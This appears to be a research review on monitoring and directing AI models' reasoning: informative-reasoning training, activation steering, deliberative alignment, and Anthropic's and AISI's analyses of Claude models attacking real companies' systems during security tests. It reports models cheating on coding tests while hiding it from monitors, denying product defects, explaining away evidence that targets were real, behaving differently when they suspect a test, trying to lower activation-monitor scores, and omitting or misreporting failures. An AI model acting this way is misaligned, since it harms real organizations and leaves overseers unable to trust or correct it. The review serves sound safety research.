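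The researchers added a limit on the reward for attempts whose reasoning was already informative, so that training would concentrate on the rest. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that penalty, the model could develop a private code, such as writing "blue" whenever it was about to cheat. The word would predict the output perfectly but mean nothing to a reader. The penalty discourages such a code because "blue" wouldn't have led to cheating before training.

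Tests of the method used three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One had learned to keep its reasoning short. Another had learned to cheat on programming tests, in training that penalized it when a monitor detected the cheating from its reasoning. The third, a customer-service model, denied product defects after training on invented documents about concealing defects and about a monitor that read its reasoning.

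| Test case | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened reasoning | Completeness and clarity, out of 4 (3.79 before shortening) | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Dishonest programming | Tasks on which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | Honest work that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Denial of defects | Cases in which the model denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
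| | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For shortened reasoning, the new training recovered 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the token savings on science questions like those used in training. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The loss was small to begin with, about 0.3 points out of 4, but it shows that methods for making models reason more briefly can have a hidden drawback. They reward short, correct answers, so they may remove steps that help a monitor but not the model.

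In the programming case, the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. The score on OpenAI's measure rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, only a little above the 0.25 that a coin flip would get. But the share of all tasks with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of that fall came from the model cheating less, since the share would have fallen to 26% even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating.

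Surprisingly, the model became more honest even though the reward didn't depend on honesty. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues had one version of the model write programs after reasoning produced by the other. They found that the improvement came mainly from the reasoning. The old model already tended to write correct programs after the new kind of reasoning, but it had rarely produced such reasoning itself. Changing the reasoning this small model wrote was therefore enough to change its behavior.

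This is a welcome result, but it complicates using the method to observe a model, because training a model to find out what it was thinking may change how it thinks and behaves. The researchers list how to control monitorability and behavior separately as a question for future work.

They also used three sets of harmful requests to train a small reasoning model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Monitors read part of its reasoning and predicted whether its response would be safe. They trained a probe, a simple program, to make the same prediction from the model's activations. The figures below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe responses and the accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing gives 50%.

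| Set of requests | Better of two monitors, before and after | Probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% and 74.6% | 71.4% and 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% and 73.4% | 74.1% and 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% and 69.8% | 68.5% and 73.6% |

The training helped every time, but the probe was more accurate than the monitors both before and after it. The activations therefore contained useful information that the monitors didn't get from the text. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because a probe learns from labeled examples of the behavior it has to predict. An overseer won't have such examples for a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before.

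Another test measured whether the written reasoning affected the model's answers. The researchers stopped a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, at different points in its reasoning on science questions and checked how likely it was to reach its eventual answer from there. They found a stretch of text that clearly shifted this probability by more than ten percentage points in only 42% of its chains of thought. After the new training, the reasoning was over 60% longer and the figure was at most 45%, a difference well within the margin of error.

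All three degraded models were built for the experiment, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models. Later training could also undo its effects. A model trained to write informative reasoning might gain more control over its reasoning in general, including the ability to conceal things. The researchers found no meaningful increase in controllability on the science questions after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, but they acknowledge that the reward can't rule one out.

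The reward also covers only reasoning that helps predict the output. In the earlier hospital example, the agent might write "I'll remove the names and send the table" before sending the patient records to a researcher. This reasoning predicts the output almost perfectly, so it would earn a high reward. A monitor reading it would know what the agent was about to do, but not whether the agent had considered that birth dates and postcodes could identify the patients.

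## Experiments that direct the content of a model's reasoning

Besides a record of what its agent considered, the hospital in the earlier example wants the agent, before it sends anyone a table, to think about whether birth dates and postcodes can identify patients. The hospital could tell the agent to consider privacy or ask the developer to train it to. A developer can also change the agent's activations directly while it works.

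### Telling a model what to think about

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could think about something on request without writing about it. The model had to write out a sentence unrelated to aquariums. One prompt also told it to think about aquariums while it wrote, and another told it not to.

To check whether the instruction worked, Lindsey needed a way to recognize aquariums in the activations. At each layer, the activations for one token are a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lindsey took the arrow for a request to talk about aquariums and subtracted the average arrow for the same request about other words. The result is a direction that stands for aquariums. The measure of how strongly a token's activations $h$ represent the direction $v$ is their cosine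 similarity:

$$\cos(h,v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

About two-thirds of the way through the network, the similarity was clearly higher when the prompt told the model to think about aquariums than when it told the model not to. Every Claude model Lindsey tested showed this difference on average, across many words and sentences. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. But the difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt just included the statement "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". The models were therefore responding to more than whether the wording next to the word was positive or negative.

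When the prompt told Opus 4.1 not to think about aquariums, the similarity was still slightly above zero, probably because the instruction itself mentions aquariums. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that a model has to represent a concept before it can suppress it. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one.

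Part of the residue may also come from measuring it with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation arrow. A concept's total strength is the similarity multiplied by that length. Suppose an instruction not to think about bread raises the similarity from 0.10 to 0.12 and shortens the arrow from 100 to 85. The concept's strength then rises only from 10 to 10.2. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B. The similarity stayed above its usual level, but the arrow shortened, which brought the total strength most of the way back down.

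Lindsey cautions that the model in the aquarium experiment may not need awareness of its internal states to produce the aquarium pattern, and that it probably uses much the same machinery as it would to talk about aquariums. The prompt might also make it intend to write related words, despite the instruction to write only the assigned text. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to its usual level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. In older models, the pattern was still present at that layer, as if they were about to say the word.

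### Holding a thought and using it

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence that models can reason with a concept as well as represent it in their activations. It describes a method that finds, for each word, the activation pattern that makes a model more likely to say that word later. Anthropic calls these patterns the J-space. When researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, none of the arithmetic appeared in the text, but "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers.

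Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to think about an unrelated concept while it factored polynomials. The concept stayed detectable on all but perhaps the hardest problems, and the model solved as many problems as it did without the instruction. This is useful for adding a thought without disrupting the task, but such a thought may not influence the task either. The hospital's agent, if told to think about privacy, could represent "privacy" throughout and still send the table, so the hospital would have to check whether the instruction changed which columns the agent removed.

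Models can control such thoughts only roughly. Most of the 25 openly released models that Kowalski and colleagues tested could make a concept stronger or weaker on a four-step scale and concentrate it toward the end of a sentence fairly well. None could confine it to a particular layer. The ability also seems to develop without anyone training for it. In two Olmo models, a combined control score from 0 to 1 rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 early in pretraining to about 0.4 by the end of training.

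Lindsey's prompts and those of Kowalski and colleagues named the concept, so some of the effect could come from reading the name. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested models without naming the concept. They borrowed a method from neuroscience in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to change it. After each sentence, the model received a score calculated from its activations, and it had to raise or lower that score over many turns. Most of the 42 scores measured patterns that had no obvious meaning.

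When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But another model of similar ability moved Gemma's score about as much by writing sentences for Gemma to read. Gemma could therefore have succeeded by learning which sentences scored well, without access to its own activations.

The researchers then supplied the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn, so the model could change only how it processed the words. Under each instruction, to raise the score or to lower it, they compared sessions with real scores to sessions with random ones. They counted only the difference between the two results as control. For example, if real scores raised the measurement by 1.5 points under the instruction to raise it and by 0.5 under the instruction to lower it, the model's control would be 1 point. Seven of ten models showed no control. The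 other three, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen models, showed differences of up to 2 points.

The two sets of results are consistent if models can mainly control what they can put into words. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude could adjust patterns in its J-space on request but had trouble adjusting patterns outside it. If models are limited in this way, an overseer could ask a model to consider privacy, but probably could not get it to adjust an unnamed pattern that correlates with careful work.

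### Training a model to reason about rules

An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, and the agent's developer may have dozens of pages of rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules themselves, along with the habit of reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, in these steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
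2. Give it requests together with the relevant written rules, and collect the reasoning and answers it produces.
3. Keep the good examples, using a grader model that can see the rules, and delete the rules from the prompts.
4. Train the model to imitate these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, with rewards from a grader that can see the rules.

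In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask how to pay for a pornographic website in a way the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, notices that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

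OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that might look harmful. Improving at both matters because a model can easily get better at one by getting worse at the other. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning about the rules from the effect of reasoning in general. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same requests and answers, and include reasoning about the rules in only one copy's training data.

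In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the safety reasoning of existing reasoning models. The small models learned the pattern of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, and those answers usually included reasoning too.

The models were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang collected eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single attempt got safe answers more than half the time. Unsafe responses had final activations more similar to those of the original model, before safety training, than safe responses did.

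Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick whichever of the eight responses was least like the original model. On three tests, this cut the share of successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. It also lowered scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11%. The selection still helped after further reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the old tendencies either.

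Small models that imitate other models' reasoning may learn it more superficially than o1, which OpenAI trained on reasoning from its own line of models. Similar activations also don't prove that the old tendencies caused the unsafe answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge this kind of training by the reasoning it produces, because a model can learn to write about a rule more thoroughly than it learns to follow it.

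Developers might instead try to train unwanted thoughts out of a model. Penalizing these thoughts can hide them without stopping the bad conduct. Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that even a penalty that removes the thoughts may leave the agent another route to the same result.

### Adding a direction to the activations

The calculation that found the aquarium direction can also find directions for habits of reasoning. Researchers average the activations where a habit occurs, subtract an average for comparison, and add some multiple of the result while the model is working:

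$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the habit and a negative one should weaken it. Researchers call this steering.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They looked for directions in the models' activations behind several habits, including backtracking (dropping an approach to try another), expressing doubt and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, adding a habit's direction raised the share of the reasoning that showed that habit, and subtracting it lowered the share.

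*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives evidence that the backtracking direction does more than make the model more likely to write "wait". The direction came from a base model, one without reasoning training, and it made the reasoning version backtrack even though it didn't correspond to backtracking words. Training seems to have repurposed a pattern that was already in the network.

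In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied what leads three 32-billion-parameter models to reconsider an answer. In about 87% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer. Across all attempts, it proposed an answer about eight times per attempt before stopping, counting repeats.

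After each proposal, the researchers had the model complete a sentence that rated its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the activations for high ratings and for low ratings, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. Adding this direction made the model less likely to follow its answer with a word such as "Wait" or "But", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The table also shows what happened when they added a small amount of confidence continuously, starting either at the beginning of an attempt or after 5,000 tokens. Accuracy is in percentage points, averaged over five sets of questions.

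| Model | Chance of a backtracking word, with confidence added and subtracted | Length and accuracy, steered from the start | Length and accuracy, steered after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −22 and +36 points | −15.2% and −2.3 | −7.1% and −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −22 and +42 points | −8.4% and −0.4 | −3.0% and +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −34 and +40 points | −20.0% and −1.2 | −10.4% and −0.7 |

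When steering began right after one of the earlier proposals, adding confidence shortened the rest of the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting confidence lengthened it by about 2,500 tokens.

The main side effect was a drop in accuracy when steering began too early. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, but only to 79.2% when steering was delayed. The AIME has just 30 problems, so these figures are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues think early confidence makes the model too sure of steps it should have reconsidered. As with the agent that checked files before deleting them, rechecking can be useful even if it usually changes nothing.

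Adding a sentence to the reasoning that confidently stated the answer made all three models stop soon afterward more often than changing the activations for a single token did. A neutral restatement of the answer had between two-fifths and two-thirds of that effect, so much of the effect came from repeating the answer. Changing the activations worked better than changing the text at making a model doubt an answer it was about to give.

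Changing a model's confidence still gives only coarse control over what it thinks about. It affects whether the model rechecks an answer, and so how long it reasons, but not which consideration it examines. An overseer could use it to make the hospital's agent hesitate before sending the table, but the agent might spend the extra time on something minor, such as checking its spelling.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to choosing what a model reasons about. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude first has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in its J-space, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several kinds of reasoning used the same pattern.

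The method did not work on every task. When Claude was reading a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed which language it named and which famous author it chose. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude has had so much practice at continuing text that it apparently doesn't need the J-space to do it. If an agent had a similarly well-practiced habit of sending whatever a researcher asked for, changing its thoughts about privacy might not affect that habit.

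### Does directing thoughts make them harder to monitor?

The hospital's instruction works only if the agent can control what it thinks about when asked. An agent with that ability might also be able to avoid thoughts that a monitor is meant to detect. In tests by Kowalski and colleagues, several kinds of activation monitor generally detected a concept when the model was prompted to think about it and missed it when the model was prompted not to.

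This isn't quite evidence that models can hide their thoughts. If a model stops thinking about bread when asked, a monitor that finds no trace of bread is correct. The model also didn't need the concept for anything, whereas an agent planning to deceive someone has to work out the plan while keeping it from the monitor. And the prompts asked for suppression openly, so anyone reading them would have known.

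In a test closer to the worrying case, Baldelli and colleagues had eight models repeat sentences that an activation monitor would flag, such as a false statement for a truthfulness monitor, and asked them to raise or lower the monitor's score. None learned to lower it, with or without written reasoning, and one, Qwen3.5-27B, learned to raise it slightly. The models had at most about 32 billion parameters and learned only from the scores in the conversation, so larger models, or models trained to evade a monitor, might do better.

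Bringing a thought to mind and keeping one out may be partly separate skills. In tests by Kowalski and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B pushed a concept furthest below its usual level but was among the weakest at bringing one up. Van Deventer and colleagues found a similar split in written reasoning: models that were good at adding things on request tended to be worse at leaving things out. An agent needs the first skill to consider privacy when an overseer asks it to, while concealment depends more on the second. If the skills are separate, developers could improve one without the other, but the evidence so far is a handful of correlations and one unusual model.

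Steering from outside doesn't depend on the model's self-control, but the model may notice it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept's direction to the activations at one of ten places in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked three small models to name the place. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, and the prompt asked about a change, so models would probably notice steering less often in ordinary use.

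Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The first group affected whether the model reported a change, and the second, one or two heads in a later layer, affected which location it named. When the researchers reset the first group, the model often reported no change even though they had given the later heads the location. So an overseer who steers a model and asks whether it noticed anything can't put much trust in a "no".

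Steering can also distort the evidence an overseer relies on. On one AIME problem, Olmo wrote that it couldn't find a better configuration, proposed 107, and then began to doubt that answer. When steered toward confidence, it described itself as "consistently arriving at 107" and stopped. The answer was correct, but the steered reasoning made the same earlier work sound more conclusive, so a reader would learn less about how sure the model had been.

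Anthropic's counterfactual reflection training provides the most promising evidence that developers can direct a model's thoughts without teaching it to hide them. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. They did not train its behavior in the task or penalize any thought. Afterward, the model behaved dishonestly less often on Anthropic's tests, even though nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" also appeared in its J-space while it worked.

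The drop in dishonest behavior matters more than the new words. A model could learn to have "integrity" in its J-space without behaving any better, and a monitor that treated the word as a good sign would then become less reliable. Researchers could check for this by giving the trained model a hidden dishonest goal and testing whether its J-space reveals the goal as clearly as the J-space of a model without that training.

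## What AI systems have been seen to think about in use and in testing

Records of long tasks show what models think about when nobody chooses the topic for them, unlike in the steering experiments, where researchers chose it. Some of the most detailed records come from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests.

In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a network. Its instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to interact with, but a configuration error gave the model access to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents and analyzed three of them closely. Anthropic concluded that the models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real and tended to explain it away.

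### How the models weighed the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 wrote that what it had found "smells like the REAL internet", then decided in its next step that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic classified how the model's reasoning treated each result it received, then showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model. Anthropic did the same for an unreleased research model, but only for the period when that model was investigating whether the internet was real.

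| How the model treated the evidence | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| As a sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| As a sign or part of a simulation | 72% | 38% |
| As ambiguous | Not reported | 24% |
| Took no position | 27% | 7% |
| Fresh copies judged it real | 79% | 66% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models in the incidents, because the fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has good reason to favor a simulation at first. Suppose that statement makes the odds 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the odds still favor a simulation by about 10 to 1. After two they are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1 against. So the model could reasonably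 dismiss the first sign, but not dozens of them.

This calculation treats the signs as independent, but a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were "very elaborate". An agent that suspects it is in an elaborate replica can check by looking for something the replica would get wrong. This check matters a great deal because the agent should stop if the systems are real, but Mythos 5 never did it systematically.

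The research model spent about 50,000 tokens on the right question, whether its environment was real. It ran several tests, some of which gave results that did look artificial, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the task, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that authorization affected its decisions but that it didn't think to check for it.

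### When a consideration didn't change the action

Anthropic also replayed Mythos 5's task from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to about 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as it had without them.

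A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from carrying out its original plan, but in 22% of replays with that line, the model looked for a simulated system to use instead. It therefore gave some weight to avoiding harm to real people, but it had to be nearly certain that the system was real before this changed what it did.

In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when it read the reminder immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing. If so, an instruction to consider privacy, given to a hospital's agent at the start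 of a long task, may have much less effect by the time the agent sends a table.

These replays all began partway through the task, when the model's context already contained its earlier steps. They can't show how the model would have behaved if the reminder or the clearer evidence had been there from the start.

The research model also had no good way to give up. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the test, so it looked for others. When Anthropic added a command that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Theories of when to stop thinking usually assume that an agent can always stop, but an agent that has to keep going may look for reasons to believe that continuing is acceptable.

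In the original incident, the research model eventually recognized a real company and ended its attack. This may have been lucky, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

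### What the models believed

When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it thought they were closer to operational failures because the models regularly called their surroundings a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

The later analysis gives some reason for doubt. When researchers paused the task and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The rate rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Of 234 actions for which the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's translations indicated a real environment for 44.

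The tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The model may have sincerely believed a badly supported conclusion or partly recognized the truth without writing it down. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Either possibility is a problem for an overseer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident despite having the relevant text, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

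### How far the incidents generalize

Anthropic found these cases by looking for harm, first in about 141,000 test runs and later in 481 million transcripts. A search like this can uncover serious failures, but it is weak evidence of how often a model in the same position would stop. Anthropic cautioned in July that the incidents were not a controlled comparison (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*).

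In a separate incident, during a test by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. This rate of about one in five is for one model on one kind of task.

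AISI's researchers examined this incident using simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too, so a single configuration error or one company's interpretation of its own model is unlikely to explain it.

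### Thinking about being tested

In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved, or the models may be recognizing that they are in a test.

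This is hard to settle because recent models think about tests so often. According to 凤凰网's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or whether the thought affected what it did.

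Anthropic's narrower measure counts a case only if the model's activations link awareness of being tested to a choice the model makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't reported whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

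Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs where it considers that it might be in a test, and in 20% of the runs where it doesn't. If it considers this in 960 of 1,000 test runs, it will break the rule in about 18 of the 1,000, or 1.8%. If it considers this in only 10% of runs in ordinary use, it will break the rule in about 18% of them. The developer could try to estimate the rate in ordinary use from the 40 test runs where the agent didn't consider that it might be in a test, but that is a small sample, and those runs probably differ from the rest in whatever made them seem real.

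An agent that would act the same way whether or not it was being tested has no practical reason to work out which is true. A model might still raise the question out of habit, and Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows it to point out a suspected test as long as it behaves consistently. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to measure how thinking about being tested affects a model's behavior, but it doesn't show what that effect is.

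peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a small attempt. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, the related model Claude Fable 5.2 took the dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

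peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model took it as information about a test. A line that mentioned good behavior but no benchmark would help separate these explanations.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking its surroundings on the grounds that they were artificial, whereas Fable 5.2 cheated less when it had been told that someone was measuring its behavior. A developer who knows only that a model was thinking about tests therefore can't predict whether it will behave better or worse in use than it did in testing.

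### First attempts and missed findings

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

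Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round of the project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking why the answers were missing would probably have taken little effort and would have changed the main conclusion, so few other checks in the project could have had a higher value of computation.

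This resembles the exam experiments, where models answered questions in page order with little regard for what each was worth. But Epoch graded finished work, which doesn't show what the models considered while producing it. A model that submits its first attempt may never have thought of trying again, or it may have looked for flaws and found none. The second explanation has some support, because the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If they can't recognize the better of two versions, telling them to make several attempts and choose one may not help much.

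The models may also have lacked knowledge that Epoch's employees pick up on the job, such as which results its readers would find surprising. Epoch could test this by giving a model that background, changing nothing else, and seeing whether it chose better findings.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares OpenAI's new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

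The instructions helped, so the models were evidently able to report many of the obstacles they had been leaving out. They may have noticed the missing file but not thought it worth mentioning, or the instructions may have led them to check their work for problems they would otherwise have missed. Researchers could tell which happened by checking whether a model mentions the missing file in its reasoning in runs where its final report leaves the file out. If it does, the model noticed the problem and needed a reason to report it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the problem without writing it down.
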